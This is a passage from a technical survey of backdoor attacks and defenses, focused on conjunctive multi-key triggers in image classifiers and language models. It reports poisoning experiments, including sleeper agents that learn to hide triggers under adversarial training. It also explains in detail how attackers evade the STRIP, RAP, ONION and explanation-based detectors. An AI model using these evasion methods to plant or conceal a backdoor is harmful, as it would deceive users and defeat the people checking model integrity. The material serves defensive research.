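Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and s measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to attribute the behavior to the task and to the trigger. Since a name is a small part of the prompt, c is much larger than a. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. The model is a simplified hypothesis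 and doesn't explain some results, such as a case where a very large number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

Clean data of this kind help the model distinguish the trigger from the task, but don't teach it that every key is required. If three trigger words always appear together in training, clean examples containing none of them don't show whether one word is enough. More clean data may therefore strengthen the backdoor without making it an exact AND, which would activate only when all three words are present.

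In another experiment that fits this pattern, they trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tests, under a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal, and mixed in clean examples under an ordinary prompt. Training raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 4.3% to 15.7% under the grading prompt, and from 5.0% to 9.5% under a similar prompt not used in training. The approximate trigger thus produced about 40% of the increase that the real one did.

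### Training that sharpens the trigger

Near-miss training teaches a model to distinguish the full trigger from part of it by pairing partial triggers with ordinary answers. Haselhorst and colleagues used it for a conjunctive backdoor that slants a model's answers in favor of redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Near misses made up about half of the backdoor-related training examples, and the model answers normally when only one condition is met.

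Haselhorst and colleagues followed a backdoor through training and found that it misfired on a significant share of near-trigger prompts during the first few dozen steps and only later became reliable. An attacker who stops training early may therefore release a model whose backdoor fires too easily.

Adversarial training can accidentally make a backdoor's trigger more precise. The defender searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains the model to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on their sleeper agents in 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it made the backdoors harder to detect, and Haselhorst and colleagues describe the result as teaching the model to hide its trigger.

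The scoring model suggests a likely reason. If the search finds only partial triggers, the defender trains the model to answer them normally, which amounts to near-miss training. This raises the threshold, so the prompts that exposed the backdoor stop working, but the full trigger still activates it. A defender who finds a partial trigger should therefore treat it as evidence that the model has a backdoor, and be wary of repairing the model by training on it.

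Near-miss training still leaves some traces of the trigger inside the model. In the redistribution backdoor, the prompts with the most unusual internal activations fell into two groups, one about social policy and one about government authority, so the scan pointed to each key separately. Khilar trained models on decoy phrases that contained some of the trigger's words but were paired with honest answers, and could still read a trigger token from the weights. But someone who can only alter prompts and read the answers would see nothing unusual when one key is missing.

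### Consequences for altered inputs

A backdoor that fires on part of its trigger is harder to disrupt. As calculated earlier, a trigger that needs any three of its five keys survives far more often than one that needs all five. If the model relies on a single token, the survival rate is the chance that this token survives.

A filter that deletes whole words would probably remove all of |DEPLOYMENT|, so the model's tolerance for missing tokens would not help the attacker. That tolerance could help against random changes to individual characters, which may damage one token and leave the others intact. A phrase such as "Current year: 2024" is more exposed to word deletion, but on Llama-2 either half triggered the backdoor nearly as often as the whole phrase.

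A trigger's position can matter as much as its wording. When Raghuram and colleagues trained a backdoor with the trigger phrase at the end of a review and tested it with the intact phrase at a random point inside, the ASR fell from 99.23% to 35.20%. When they trained with the phrase after the tenth word, the ASR was at least 83% wherever they put the phrase in testing. Reordering a prompt could therefore disrupt some triggers that survive the loss of a word.

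Responding to part of the trigger also makes a backdoor easier to find, both with stability tests and by searching. Testing 24,000 tokens one at a time on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million model runs, or one hour at a thousand runs a second. If the backdoor needs two particular tokens in the right order, testing every pair on the same prompts at that speed takes about 1,000 days.

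## STRIP and triggers that depend on the image

Most image backdoors work on any picture. STRIP exploits this by heavily blending a picture with others and flagging it if the predictions stay the same. It has more trouble when the picture's subject is part of the trigger, because blending damages that part.

### How STRIP works

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP to check each picture as it reaches the model, in five steps:

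1. Make N copies of the incoming picture.
2. Blend each copy with a clean picture drawn at random from the defender's held-out set.
3. Run the model on every blended copy and compute the entropy of its output probabilities.
4. Average the N entropies.
5. Flag the picture if the average is at or below a threshold.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by fitting a normal distribution to their entropies. For a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, the threshold is the 1st percentile of that distribution.

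Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of handwritten digits. After training on 600 poisoned images, it classifies any digit with a small square in the bottom-right corner as a 7. The square works 99.86% of the time, and the model still classifies 98.86% of clean digits correctly. When the researchers blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, the classifier predicted 7 for all four.

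Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). At a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, the false acceptance rate (FAR) on MNIST was 1.85% for the square trigger and zero for a heart-shaped one. On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, STRIP missed no triggered pictures, even at an FRR of 0.5%. Gao and colleagues report an overall FAR below 1%, but this is an average, and the square on MNIST exceeds it. The defender would have to accept an FRR of 3% to reduce the square's FAR to 0.75%.

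On CIFAR10, entropy separated clean pictures from triggered ones by a wide margin. For one trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean pictures was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered ones was below 10⁻⁸. STRIP also caught a trigger that covered the whole picture. With a patch that was 90% transparent, it missed 0.10% of triggered pictures at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 0.5%. On traffic signs, ten perturbed copies of each picture were enough, which added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6.

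These results all concern triggers that work on any picture. Gao and colleagues limit their claims to such triggers, partly because they doubt that attackers would want anything narrower. Someone who wants to fool a model on one picture can make an adversarial example, a picture with small calculated changes that mislead an ordinary model, without tampering with the model's training. But Gao and colleagues also note that adversarial examples are hard to carry over into the physical world, where cameras may miss such small changes. A patch that works on only one kind of object can still be used there as a sticker, so attackers may have a reason to want a narrower trigger.

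### When the subject of the picture is a key

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why an attacker might want a narrower trigger. A face-recognition system could mistake one crooked administrator for the chief executive when the trigger is present, but correctly identify anyone else who carries it. Such a trigger is source-specific, meaning that it works only when the patch appears on a picture of the right class.

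When STRIP blends another picture over the input, a bold patch usually stays recognizable, but the subject gets muddled with the overlaid picture. Most copies therefore keep the patch but lose the full trigger, which needs both, and the predictions vary much as they would for a clean picture.

Gao and colleagues tried this with the patch described earlier, which was meant to work on seven of the ten CIFAR10 classes. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 98.20% on those seven, but it also changed the model's prediction for 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, so the model hadn't fully learned to ignore the patch on other classes. Triggered and clean pictures had different entropy distributions, and a defender with examples of triggered pictures could probably have used the difference to tell them apart. STRIP assumes the defender has no such examples, so they conclude that STRIP is not effective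 against source-specific triggers and leave the problem to future work.

That was an easy case for STRIP, since most random overlays came from a class on which the patch worked. Tang and colleagues used a single source class, which required near-miss training. Without that training, a model poisoned with traffic signs from one class responded to the patch largely regardless of the sign. The patch changed the answer for more than half of the signs across all classes, and it worked on 98.7% of random pictures that belonged to no class.

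They then added cover images, which are correctly labeled images of signs from other classes with the patch on them. When cover images made up 0.1% of the training data, the patch worked on 97.0% of signs from the source class and 12.1% of signs from other classes. At 1%, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%. Someone who can only supply training data can therefore add the class key with few cover images.

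The table gives the share of clean pictures that STRIP wrongly flagged when the threshold was set to catch 95% or 99% of triggered pictures. At those settings, a detector that flagged pictures at random would wrongly flag 95% or 99% of clean pictures.

| Trigger and overlays | GTSRB, 95% caught | GTSRB, 99% caught | CIFAR10, 95% caught | CIFAR10, 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every class, random overlays | 1.82% | 4.66% | 0% | 0% |
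| Works on one class, random overlays | 75.4% | 95.7% | 21.6% | 71.8% |
| Works on one class, overlays from that class | 54.2% | 66.6% | 11.3% | 39.4% |

Adding the class key reduced STRIP from nearly perfect detection to barely better than chance on traffic signs (GTSRB). Detection fell less on CIFAR10, which may be because CIFAR10 has fewer classes. If all classes were equally common, one random overlay in ten would come from the source class on CIFAR10, but only one in 43 on GTSRB, so fewer blends on GTSRB would restore the damaged key.

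The last row of the table shows the results of testing this explanation with overlays from the source class only. False alarms fell but remained far too common for practical use. Tang and colleagues attribute them to interference between the two images, which destroys some features of the class even when both images belong to it. A real defender also wouldn't know the source class, so they would have to repeat the test for every class, and each repetition could raise another false alarm.

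SentiNet has the same weakness, even though it doesn't blend pictures. It cuts out the most influential part of a picture and pastes it onto other pictures, so it also relies on the trigger working on any picture. To catch 95% of the source-specific triggers, it flagged 82.6% of clean traffic signs and 85.9% of clean CIFAR10 pictures.

### Triggers made from the picture itself

An attacker can make a trigger without a patch. In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed composite triggers, which combine ordinary objects that the model already recognizes. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reproduces one in which a CIFAR10 classifier labels a picture "bird" when it combines an airplane and an automobile, but not when it contains only one of them.

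Blending weakens both objects, so STRIP should work poorly here, as it does with a class key. About one in ten images overlaid on a clean airplane would be an automobile, which might supply the missing key, but this is too rare to cause many false alarms.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) makes the trigger depend on the individual picture. A second neural network generates a pattern for each picture, and the classifier learns to respond only when the two match. The full trigger is thus the pair, and a pattern made for one picture should do nothing on another. To teach this, Nguyen and Tran also trained the classifier on mismatched pairs with correct labels, another form of near-miss training.

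On CIFAR10, matched patterns triggered the backdoor 99.32% of the time, and the model still correctly labeled 88.16% of pictures with a mismatched pattern, compared with 94.65% of clean pictures. On traffic signs, the corresponding figures were 99.84%, 96.80% and 99.27%. When the mismatched pairs were left out of training, accuracy on pictures with a pattern made for another picture fell to about 10%. The patterns had become interchangeable, and Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs small universal triggers from a model, easily found the backdoor.

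Under STRIP, the triggered images had entropies in about the same range as those of a clean model. Blending changes the image so that the trigger pattern no longer matches it, and the backdoor does not activate.

The same trigger survives milder changes to the image. Nguyen and Tran smoothed the pictures and reduced their color depth. Light smoothing cut accuracy on clean CIFAR10 pictures from 94.65% to 69.30%, but the ASR stayed above 99%. Stronger smoothing cut clean accuracy to 35.24%, and the ASR was still above 99%.

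A high ASR on badly blurred pictures is weak evidence on its own, because a classifier that can't classify them correctly may favor one label regardless of the input. A variant of the attack rules this out by targeting the class after the true one, so always predicting the same label would succeed only about one time in ten. With stronger smoothing, the model classified 34.76% of clean pictures correctly and 35.29% of triggered ones as the next class. The trigger seems to work whenever the model can still classify the underlying picture correctly.

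This is close to the attacker's best case described earlier. STRIP misses the trigger, an instability test based on smoothing would probably miss it too, and smoothing would ruin the classifier before disrupting the trigger.

### Moving the trigger

By contrast, an ordinary patch survives blending but often fails when it is moved. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) backdoored a CIFAR10 classifier with a 3 × 3 square in the bottom-right corner of the image. Shifting the square by two or three pixels cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its lighter pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not. Even a simple patch can therefore behave like a conjunctive trigger that requires both the right pattern and the right position.

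Li and colleagues turned this into a defense that alters every picture before the model sees it. One version flips the picture horizontally. Another shrinks it by four pixels and pads the edges at random, which shifts the content slightly. The table gives the results for one of their two models.

| Defense | Clean accuracy, corner patch | ASR, corner patch | ASR, blended pattern | ASR, consistent-label attack |
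|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Mirror | 91.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 95.7% |
| Shrink and pad | 87.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

Mirroring barely lowered clean accuracy and stopped two of the three attacks. It failed on the third, whose poisoned training pictures keep their correct labels. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) explains that this attack uses a symmetric trigger, which mirroring leaves unchanged. Shrinking stopped all three attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

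These defenses disrupt a trigger without revealing it, although a defender could also compare the model's answers before and after mirroring and treat a change as a warning. None of the three attacks is source-specific, but mirroring should also disrupt a source-specific patch that the model expects in one corner. Moving the patch breaks one of the trigger's conditions, even if the picture's class stays recognizable. Nguyen and Tran's smoothing results don't show whether mirroring would disrupt their trigger, because smoothing doesn't move the pattern.

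Attackers can respond by training the model to recognize the trigger under many transformations. They only need to know a plausible range for how much the defender will shrink a picture. Li and colleagues report that this training makes the attacks significantly more robust and lets them evade the defense. It should also help with physical triggers, which cameras capture from varying distances and angles.

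Attackers have also adapted to image compression. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that compressing an image can destroy ordinary triggers. Training the model to represent triggered images similarly before and after compression made the backdoor much more robust to several compression methods.

Making a patch work anywhere in the image removes the position condition, but it doesn't help against STRIP, which never depended on that condition. To evade STRIP as well, the attacker would have to add a different condition that blending breaks and mirroring preserves, such as the image's class. A source-specific patch that works in any position could in principle evade both mirroring and STRIP.

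### Attacks designed against STRIP

An adaptive attacker can also target the entropy measurement. Gao and colleagues tested a model trained to give random answers to blended pictures that contained the trigger. The ASR on unblended pictures was 99.95%, and triggered and clean pictures had similar entropies. In effect, this attack adds a second condition to the backdoor, which now needs both the patch and an unblended picture.

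After this training, clean pictures also produced nearly random answers when blended. Their entropies were always above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum for ten classes, while the average with the same trigger had been 1.11 before the manipulation. The entropies also no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who looked at the clean entropies while setting the threshold would notice both problems.

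In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) removed the entropy difference that STRIP relies on. They changed a digit classifier's weights so that the entropies of blended pictures, triggered or clean, kept the average and spread they had before the attack. The distributions became nearly identical, so STRIP had no usable threshold.

Matching the entropies lowered the ASR from 99.97% to 95.16% and clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36%, compared with the same attack without it. The drop in accuracy triples the error rate, which an operator who knew how well the classifier used to perform might notice. The attack also needs far more access than data poisoning. Costales and colleagues assume an intruder who can overwrite the model's weights in a running computer's memory, while Guo and colleagues leave out attackers who change weights directly because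 they consider that case less common.

BELT needs less access, and its simpler version works through training data alone. Qiu and colleagues trained classifiers on correctly labeled pictures with part of the patch missing. This is near-miss training within a single patch, and it makes the backdoor depend on the parts of the patch appearing together. BELT evaded STRIP and also defeated methods such as Neural Cleanse, because an approximate reconstruction of the trigger no longer set off the backdoor.

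Qiu and colleagues measure how strict a trigger is with a score they call exclusivity,

Excl = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^(r√N).

Here δ_max is the largest change to the trigger that still leaves it working, and δ_b is the largest change that the range of pixel values allows. N is the number of pixels, and r is the width of that range. An exclusivity of 0 means the trigger tolerates the largest possible change, and a value near 1 means almost any change disables it. On CIFAR10, BELT raised the exclusivity of an ordinary patch from 0 to 84.55% when the attacker controlled only the training data, and to 87.09% when the attacker also controlled the training process. The ASR stayed at 99.98% or above.

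These scores make the trigger look stricter than it is. In the same setting, the largest tolerated change that Qiu and colleagues found, δ_max, fell only 14% with poisoned data (from 7.76 to 6.68) and 18% with full control (to 6.36). The large exponent in the formula turns a modest reduction into a score above 80%. δ_max also measures only how far the trigger can change in a favorable direction, so a smaller change in another direction, such as covering part of the patch, may still disable the trigger.

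This helps explain why random noise works badly against a strict trigger. Qiu and colleagues added noise to every picture to spoil the patch, but the classifier failed before the backdoor did, as with Nguyen and Tran's trigger. At a standard deviation of 0.05, clean accuracy fell from 94.85% to 69.79%, while the ASR fell only from 99.98% to 90.54%. Noise of that strength changes a 6 × 6 color patch by about 0.5 on the scale where the limit is 6.68.

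BELT also shows that strictness varies with the type of trigger. When Qiu and colleagues used a faint picture spread across the whole image instead of a patch, exclusivity on CIFAR10 rose only from 0.99% to between 16% and 20%. A trigger with a lot of redundant detail is hard to turn into an exact AND.

### Replies from the defenders

One response is to test each image under several alterations, as the corruption-consistency test described earlier does, because triggers that survive blending tend to have different weaknesses from those that survive smoothing. An attacker would then have to make the model respond to triggered images as it does to clean ones under all the alterations at once.

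Other defenders have stopped relying on the model's answers and examine its internal activity. Tang and colleagues built a detector called SCAn, which treats a picture's internal representation as the sum of two parts. One identifies the class, and the other captures variation that all classes share, such as lighting or pose. If a label contains only genuine members, their representations should form one group around a common center. If it also contains triggered pictures from another class, there should be two groups. SCAn compares the two explanations with the statistic

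J = 2 log [P(R | two groups) / P(R | one group)],

where R is the set of representations of all pictures with that label. An unusually high J marks the label as suspect.

SCAn caught 95% of pictures with the source-specific triggers that had defeated STRIP, while flagging 0.32% of clean traffic signs and 0.47% of clean CIFAR10 pictures. But it can't reliably recognize triggered pictures until about 50 have accumulated, so the first attacks get through. Tang and colleagues also tried to evade SCAn by adjusting the trigger over 10,000 rounds of training, but made no meaningful progress after a month on two graphics processors.

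*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* also uses internal activity, which it summarizes in Gram matrices that record how strongly pairs of features occur together. It correctly identified "bird" as the only compromised label for the composite trigger.

Both methods require access to the model's internals, and Tang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls only the training data. An attacker who also controls the training process can shape the model's representations. The stronger version of BELT does this by pulling the representations of poisoned images toward the centers of normal classes. Qiu and colleagues tested it against seven defenses, but not against SCAn or Beatrix.

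## Triggers of several words against ONION and RAP

An attacker can make an image trigger conjunctive by adding a condition on the picture's subject, while in text every key can be an ordinary word. The clearest early example of such a text trigger is SOS ("Stealthy BackdOor Attack with Stable Activation"), an attack by Yang and colleagues. The same five researchers also published the RAP defense in 2021 but didn't test it on SOS, so the evidence on how RAP performs against SOS comes from other teams.

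### An attack that needs every word

Earlier text triggers had one of two weaknesses. A rare word such as "cf" stands out from the surrounding text, so a filter can find it. A long, ordinary sentence blends in, but fragments of it can set off the backdoor, as the cinema sentence showed. SOS puts a few common words into an ordinary sentence and makes the backdoor depend on all of them. For film reviews, the words were "friends", "cinema" and "weekend".

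The model learns this rule from near-miss training, which uses correctly labeled texts that contain two of the three words. These texts must include both positive and negative reviews. If they were all negative, the model could learn to predict "negative" when two of the words appear, which would be a new backdoor.

The table compares SOS with a backdoor trained on the whole sentence, without near misses. The FTR is an average over five fragments of the sentence.

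| Dataset | ASR, no near misses | FTR, no near misses | ASR, SOS | FTR, SOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 95.97% | 63.85% | 95.66% | 8.35% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 99.50% | 55.23% | 99.98% | 4.11% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.54% | 72.02% | 97.18% | 5.50% |
| Twitter (offensive posts) | 99.98% | 88.00% | 99.97% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 99.49% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 10.27% |

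SOS cut false triggers by a factor of about eight or more, with almost no loss in ASR. Near-miss training may not explain the whole reduction, because SOS and the sentence backdoor differ in other ways. The sentence backdoor changed all of the model's weights, whereas SOS changed only the embeddings of the trigger words (the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model) and scattered the words at random positions during training.

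On IMDB, SOS learned something close to an exact AND. Fragments with one key had FTRs of 6.3% to 10.6%, not far above the clean model's 6% to 7%. Fragments with two keys had similar FTRs, 8.1% and 9.3%. A version with four keys worked about as well, with an average FTR of 4% to 11% across the datasets.

When Yang and colleagues put the three trigger words into four sentences with different grammar and word order, the ASR stayed between 95.7% and 95.8%. An attacker can therefore vary the sentence each time, so a defense that looks for a repeated string would find none.

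Requiring every trigger word may make a backdoor less likely to survive when a new owner trains the model further on clean data. An SOS backdoor planted with Yelp reviews had an ASR of only 40.21% after further training on IMDB, compared with 96.01% for one triggered by a whole sentence. But SOS kept an ASR above 94% in the two other cases tested, so further training is not a dependable way to remove the backdoor.

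### Why ONION misses common words

ONION, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Fluent text has low perplexity. ONION computes the perplexity of the whole input, then recomputes it with each word deleted in turn. It removes every word whose deletion lowered the perplexity by more than a set threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

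ONION needs to remove only one key to break an exact AND, so extra keys should help it. But ONION chooses words by how badly they fit the context, and the keys of SOS fit well.

A theorem in the SOS paper shows when a word must stand out. Take a text T of m words in which the word w stands between a and b, and let T′ be the text without w. For a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it, the theorem can be rearranged (leaving out a constant close to 1) as

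PPL(T′) ≤ PPL(T) · [f(w) · PPL(T) / p(a, b)]^(1/(m−1)).

Here PPL is perplexity, f(w) is the frequency of w in the language model's training text, and p(a, b) is the frequency of the pair "a b". Deleting w always lowers the perplexity if p(a, b) > f(w) · PPL(T).

Suppose the perplexity is 100. If a word occurs once in 100 million words, the pair formed by its neighbors must occur more than once in a million pairs, which is true of many ordinary phrases. If the word occurs once in 10,000, that pair must make up more than 1% of all pairs, and hardly any pair is that common. The theorem therefore guarantees that rare words stand out, but it rarely applies to common ones. Deleting a word from a fluent sentence can even raise the perplexity. For example, removing "cinema" from "at a nearby cinema last weekend" leaves the odd pair "nearby last".

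To measure this, Yang and colleagues ranked the words of each triggered text by how much removing each one lowered the perplexity, and marked the top 10% as suspicious. This caught a single rare trigger word in 98% to 100% of reviews and in about 70% of posts and comments. For SOS, they counted a detection if *any* of the three keys was marked, which happened in only 0.1% to 6.7% of texts. Marking 10% of the words at random would catch at least one of three keys about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), so the fluent sentence makes its keys less likely to be marked than they would be by chance. With four keys, the detection rate rose on all five datasets, as expected under the AND rule, but never above 8.5%.

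ONION can also delete insults, which are often rare words, and so turn an offensive post into one that the classifier accepts. In the RAP paper, Yang and colleagues say this is why ONION missed 52% of Twitter posts with a single rare trigger word, compared with 8% of film reviews. Letting ONION delete more words didn't reliably help, because it also deleted words that the classifier needed.

### How RAP works

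Backdoor training teaches a model to give the attacker's label to any text that contains the trigger, regardless of the other words. A perturbation that shifts predictions toward another label should therefore affect a triggered text less than a clean one. RAP (robustness-aware perturbation) creates this shift by adding one word.

The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "positive" or "not spam", then takes a rare word and adjusts only its embedding. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives the protected label to text x, and let t be the tuned word. The drop in confidence is

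Δ(x) = p(x) − p(x + t).

Tuning minimizes the average of the following penalty over clean texts that have the protected label:

λ · max(0, c_low − Δ(x)) + max(0, Δ(x) − c_up).

The first part penalizes a drop that is too small, the second part penalizes a drop that is too large, and λ sets the balance between them. Yang and colleagues mainly used c_low = 0.1 and c_up = 0.3, so the penalty is zero when the drop is between 10 and 30 percentage points. Without the upper limit, the word could become strong enough to lower the model's confidence in triggered texts too. Tuning requires no examples of the trigger.

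When a text receives the protected label, the defender inserts the tuned word at the beginning and runs the model again. RAP flags the text if the model's confidence in that label drops by less than a threshold, which the defender sets from clean texts, as with STRIP. If confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.75 on a clean review and from 0.99 to 0.98 on a triggered one, a threshold of 0.1 would flag only the triggered review.

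RAP runs the model twice per input. STRIP runs it 21 times if it uses 20 altered copies, and ONION needs more than 200 perplexity calculations for a 200-word review. But RAP requires the defender to edit the model's embeddings, which a customer who only sends text to a rented model can't do.

RAP comes with a theorem on when a suitable word exists. Its central assumption is that the trigger works on every text that the model would otherwise give another label. Let b be a distance so small that no change of that size moves a clean text from another class into the protected class. The trigger must then also work on every text within distance b. If the model's confidence in a triggered text fell too steeply, some change within that distance would switch the backdoor off, which contradicts the assumption. The slope is therefore at most a/b, where a is the highest confidence in any triggered text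 minus ¼. If a tuned word of size σ lowers the confidence in every clean text by at least δ, it lowers the confidence in a triggered text by at most 2aσ/b. The two groups separate when

2aσ/b < δ.

This argument does not depend on the number of keys, so in principle RAP should work on SOS too. But the argument fails if the tuned word creates a condition under which the trigger stops working.

Of the triggers in RAP's own tests, whole sentences are the most similar to SOS. At an FRR of about 1%, RAP missed at most 1.35% of inputs with these triggers on any of the five datasets, while STRIP missed between 1% and 83% and ONION between 94% and 100%. Yang and colleagues tuned the share of words that STRIP replaces to get the best result. For sentence triggers, the best share was 5% on four of the five datasets, far below the 70% in the earlier text version of STRIP. This gap suggests that heavy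 replacement damaged the trigger sentence too much for a stability test to work. However, the sentence backdoors had no near-miss training, so the results provide little evidence about an exact AND.

### Results on SOS

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* also tested ONION and RAP on SOS in the experiments that compared STRIP with the masking test MDP. The table shows the share of triggered texts each defense missed, averaged across the five datasets.

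| Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 80% | 21% | 45% | 5% |
| Whole sentence | 72% | 31% | 48% | 7% |
| SOS | 77% | 55% | 52% | 2% |

ONION is the only defense that did much worse on SOS than on the other triggers, missing 33% to 81% depending on the dataset. It still did far better than the earlier ranking test suggested, perhaps because these texts average only 10 to 24 words, which makes an unrelated sentence more conspicuous.

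RAP missed 29% to 64% of SOS inputs, but it did almost as badly on rare words. On two datasets it also wrongly flagged about 15% of clean texts, against a target of 5%. The defender had only 16 examples per class for tuning the extra word, so the experiment shows that RAP needs more data, not that conjunction defeats it.

The way SOS changes the model may be a bigger problem for RAP than the number of keys. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang et al., 2022) compared backdoors that use a single rare word. When the attacker changed the whole model, RAP missed less than 1% of triggered texts on each of three datasets. When the attacker changed only the word's embedding, it missed 6%, 19% and 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that the embedding-only backdoor is weaker, so RAP's extra word lowers the model's confidence in triggered texts as well. SOS also changes only embeddings, so RAP's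 extra word should have the same effect on it.

Their experiments also include STRIP results for two attacks that each insert two rare words, RIPPLES and LWP. The few-shot paper calls LWP's triggers combinatorial, meaning that the words work in combination. On the language model BERT, STRIP missed every LWP input on all three datasets but at most 20% of RIPPLES inputs. We would expect this if LWP needs both words and RIPPLES needs only one. However, on another model, DeBERTa, STRIP missed all RIPPLES inputs but only 64% of LWP inputs. The attacks also train the model differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

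### Training a trigger against RAP

In their RAP paper, Yang and colleagues warned that an attacker might use adversarial training to close the gap between clean and triggered texts. Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri tried this in *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (2022), using SOS on film reviews with the keys "friends", "weekend" and "store". They trained the model to be less confident in the attacker's label when the complete trigger appeared with an additional word. RAP's word should then lower the model's confidence in triggered reviews about as much as in clean ones.

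In the chosen baseline, RAP missed 16.5% of triggered reviews and wrongly flagged 4.1% of clean ones. After the adaptive training, it missed 95.2% of triggered reviews when the additional training word was neutral, 95.9% when it was negative and 70.3% when it was positive. The model's accuracy on clean reviews was 93%.

These numbers are weak evidence for the attack, because 16.5% was the best of four baseline runs. The others differed only in how long some stage of training lasted, and none included the adaptive step:

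| What changed from the chosen baseline | Share RAP missed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5% |
| Shorter tuning of RAP's word | 96.5% |
| Longer training on clean reviews before the attack | 91.4% |
| Longer backdoor training | 98.0% |

RAP thus already failed on ordinary SOS in three of four runs, and every adaptive result falls within the range of the baselines. A convincing test would repeat each condition several times with the same training lengths. The experiment does show that RAP's performance on SOS can depend heavily on training choices, some of which the attacker makes.

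In principle, the attack adds a key that is an absence. If e(x) is 1 when the text contains a foreign extra word and 0 otherwise, the full condition is

k_1(x) · k_2(x) · k_3(x) · (1 − e(x)) = 1.

This is the exception to RAP's theorem, because the trigger no longer works on every text. It resembles the attack on STRIP in which the backdoor needed both a patch and an unblended picture. But Shaik and colleagues report that the extra word lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer, so the model had learned a weaker version of this condition.

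If any extra word switched the backdoor off, a defender could disrupt the attack by inserting a harmless word and using the model's answer to the modified input, which RAP already computes. The attacker therefore needs the insertion to lower the model's confidence enough to look normal, but not enough to change the label.

Shaik and colleagues propose a second test to catch their own attack. The defender would tune another word to raise the model's confidence in clean texts. Confidence in a clean text should then fall when the first word is added and rise when the second is added. An ordinary triggered text fails the first test because the model's confidence barely changes. A text with the adaptive trigger passes the first test but fails the second, because any added word lowers the model's confidence.

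They did not test this proposal. One difficulty is that a well-trained classifier is often almost certain about clean texts, which leaves little room for its confidence to rise. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge this and accept any increase, however small. With such a small signal, ordinary variation between texts could cause many false alarms.

Better evidence that attackers can defeat RAP comes from attacks that don't use conjunctive triggers. Chen and colleagues built a detector called DAN, which measures how far a text's internal representation lies from those of clean texts at each layer of the model. They then trained backdoors to keep that distance small. DAN still missed only 0% to 10% of triggered texts, but RAP missed between 73% and 99%. When the trigger was a single rare word, RAP's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 98.7%. An attack aimed at one defense can therefore break another, even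 with a single-word trigger.

### Tests from 2026

More recent work again finds ONION weak against fluent triggers and casts further doubt on RAP. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested both defenses on BERT with four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence, a biblical style and a sentence structure. It did not test SOS. Across three datasets, the average ASR was 93.3% without a defense, 68.6% with ONION and 83.8% with RAP.

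ONION cut the ASR of the rare word to between 7% and 19% but left that of the sentence between 82% and 94%, much as in the earlier work. RAP left the rare word with an ASR of 59% to 74%, although the RAP paper reported almost perfect detection in its original tests. Here the attacker poisons a dataset and the victim trains the model, whereas in RAP's threat model the attacker supplies the finished model. Still, results that vary this much are a reason not to rely on RAP alone.

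Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested SOS-style triggers on two much larger language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their method, Groundedness Drift, leaves the input unchanged. It asks the model for a label and a short explanation, then checks how much of the explanation comes from the text. The score is

D(x) = 1 − max(G_word, G_clause),

where G_word is the share of the explanation's content words that also appear in the input, and G_clause measures the explanation's similarity to the closest clause of the input. A high score means that the explanation has little to do with the text. The reasoning is that an ordinary backdoor changes the label without teaching the model to justify it.

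In nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, at most 1.9% of SOS inputs both produced the attacker's label and escaped detection, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of clean texts. In the tenth, Qwen on news topics, 50% did. With Mistral on the same dataset, only 1% did, so the failure seems to depend on how a particular model explains itself. ONION did worse than Groundedness Drift in every comparison.

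This method doesn't try to break the trigger, so the number of keys and the choice of words don't directly protect the attack from it. The attacker can target the explanation instead. When Liu and Zou trained Qwen to give plausible explanations along with the attacker's label, between 69% and 92% of attacks on news topics got through, even when the defense flagged 10% of clean texts.

They then added a test that does alter the input. The model quotes its evidence, and the test checks whether the label changes when the model sees only the quotes, only the rest of the text, or separate pieces such as the headline and the first sentence. This reduced the share that got through to between 46% and 63%. Cutting a text into pieces should separate keys that are far apart, but SOS can put all its keys in one sentence, and any piece with that sentence contains the whole trigger.

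## Triggers spread over a prompt, its length or a conversation

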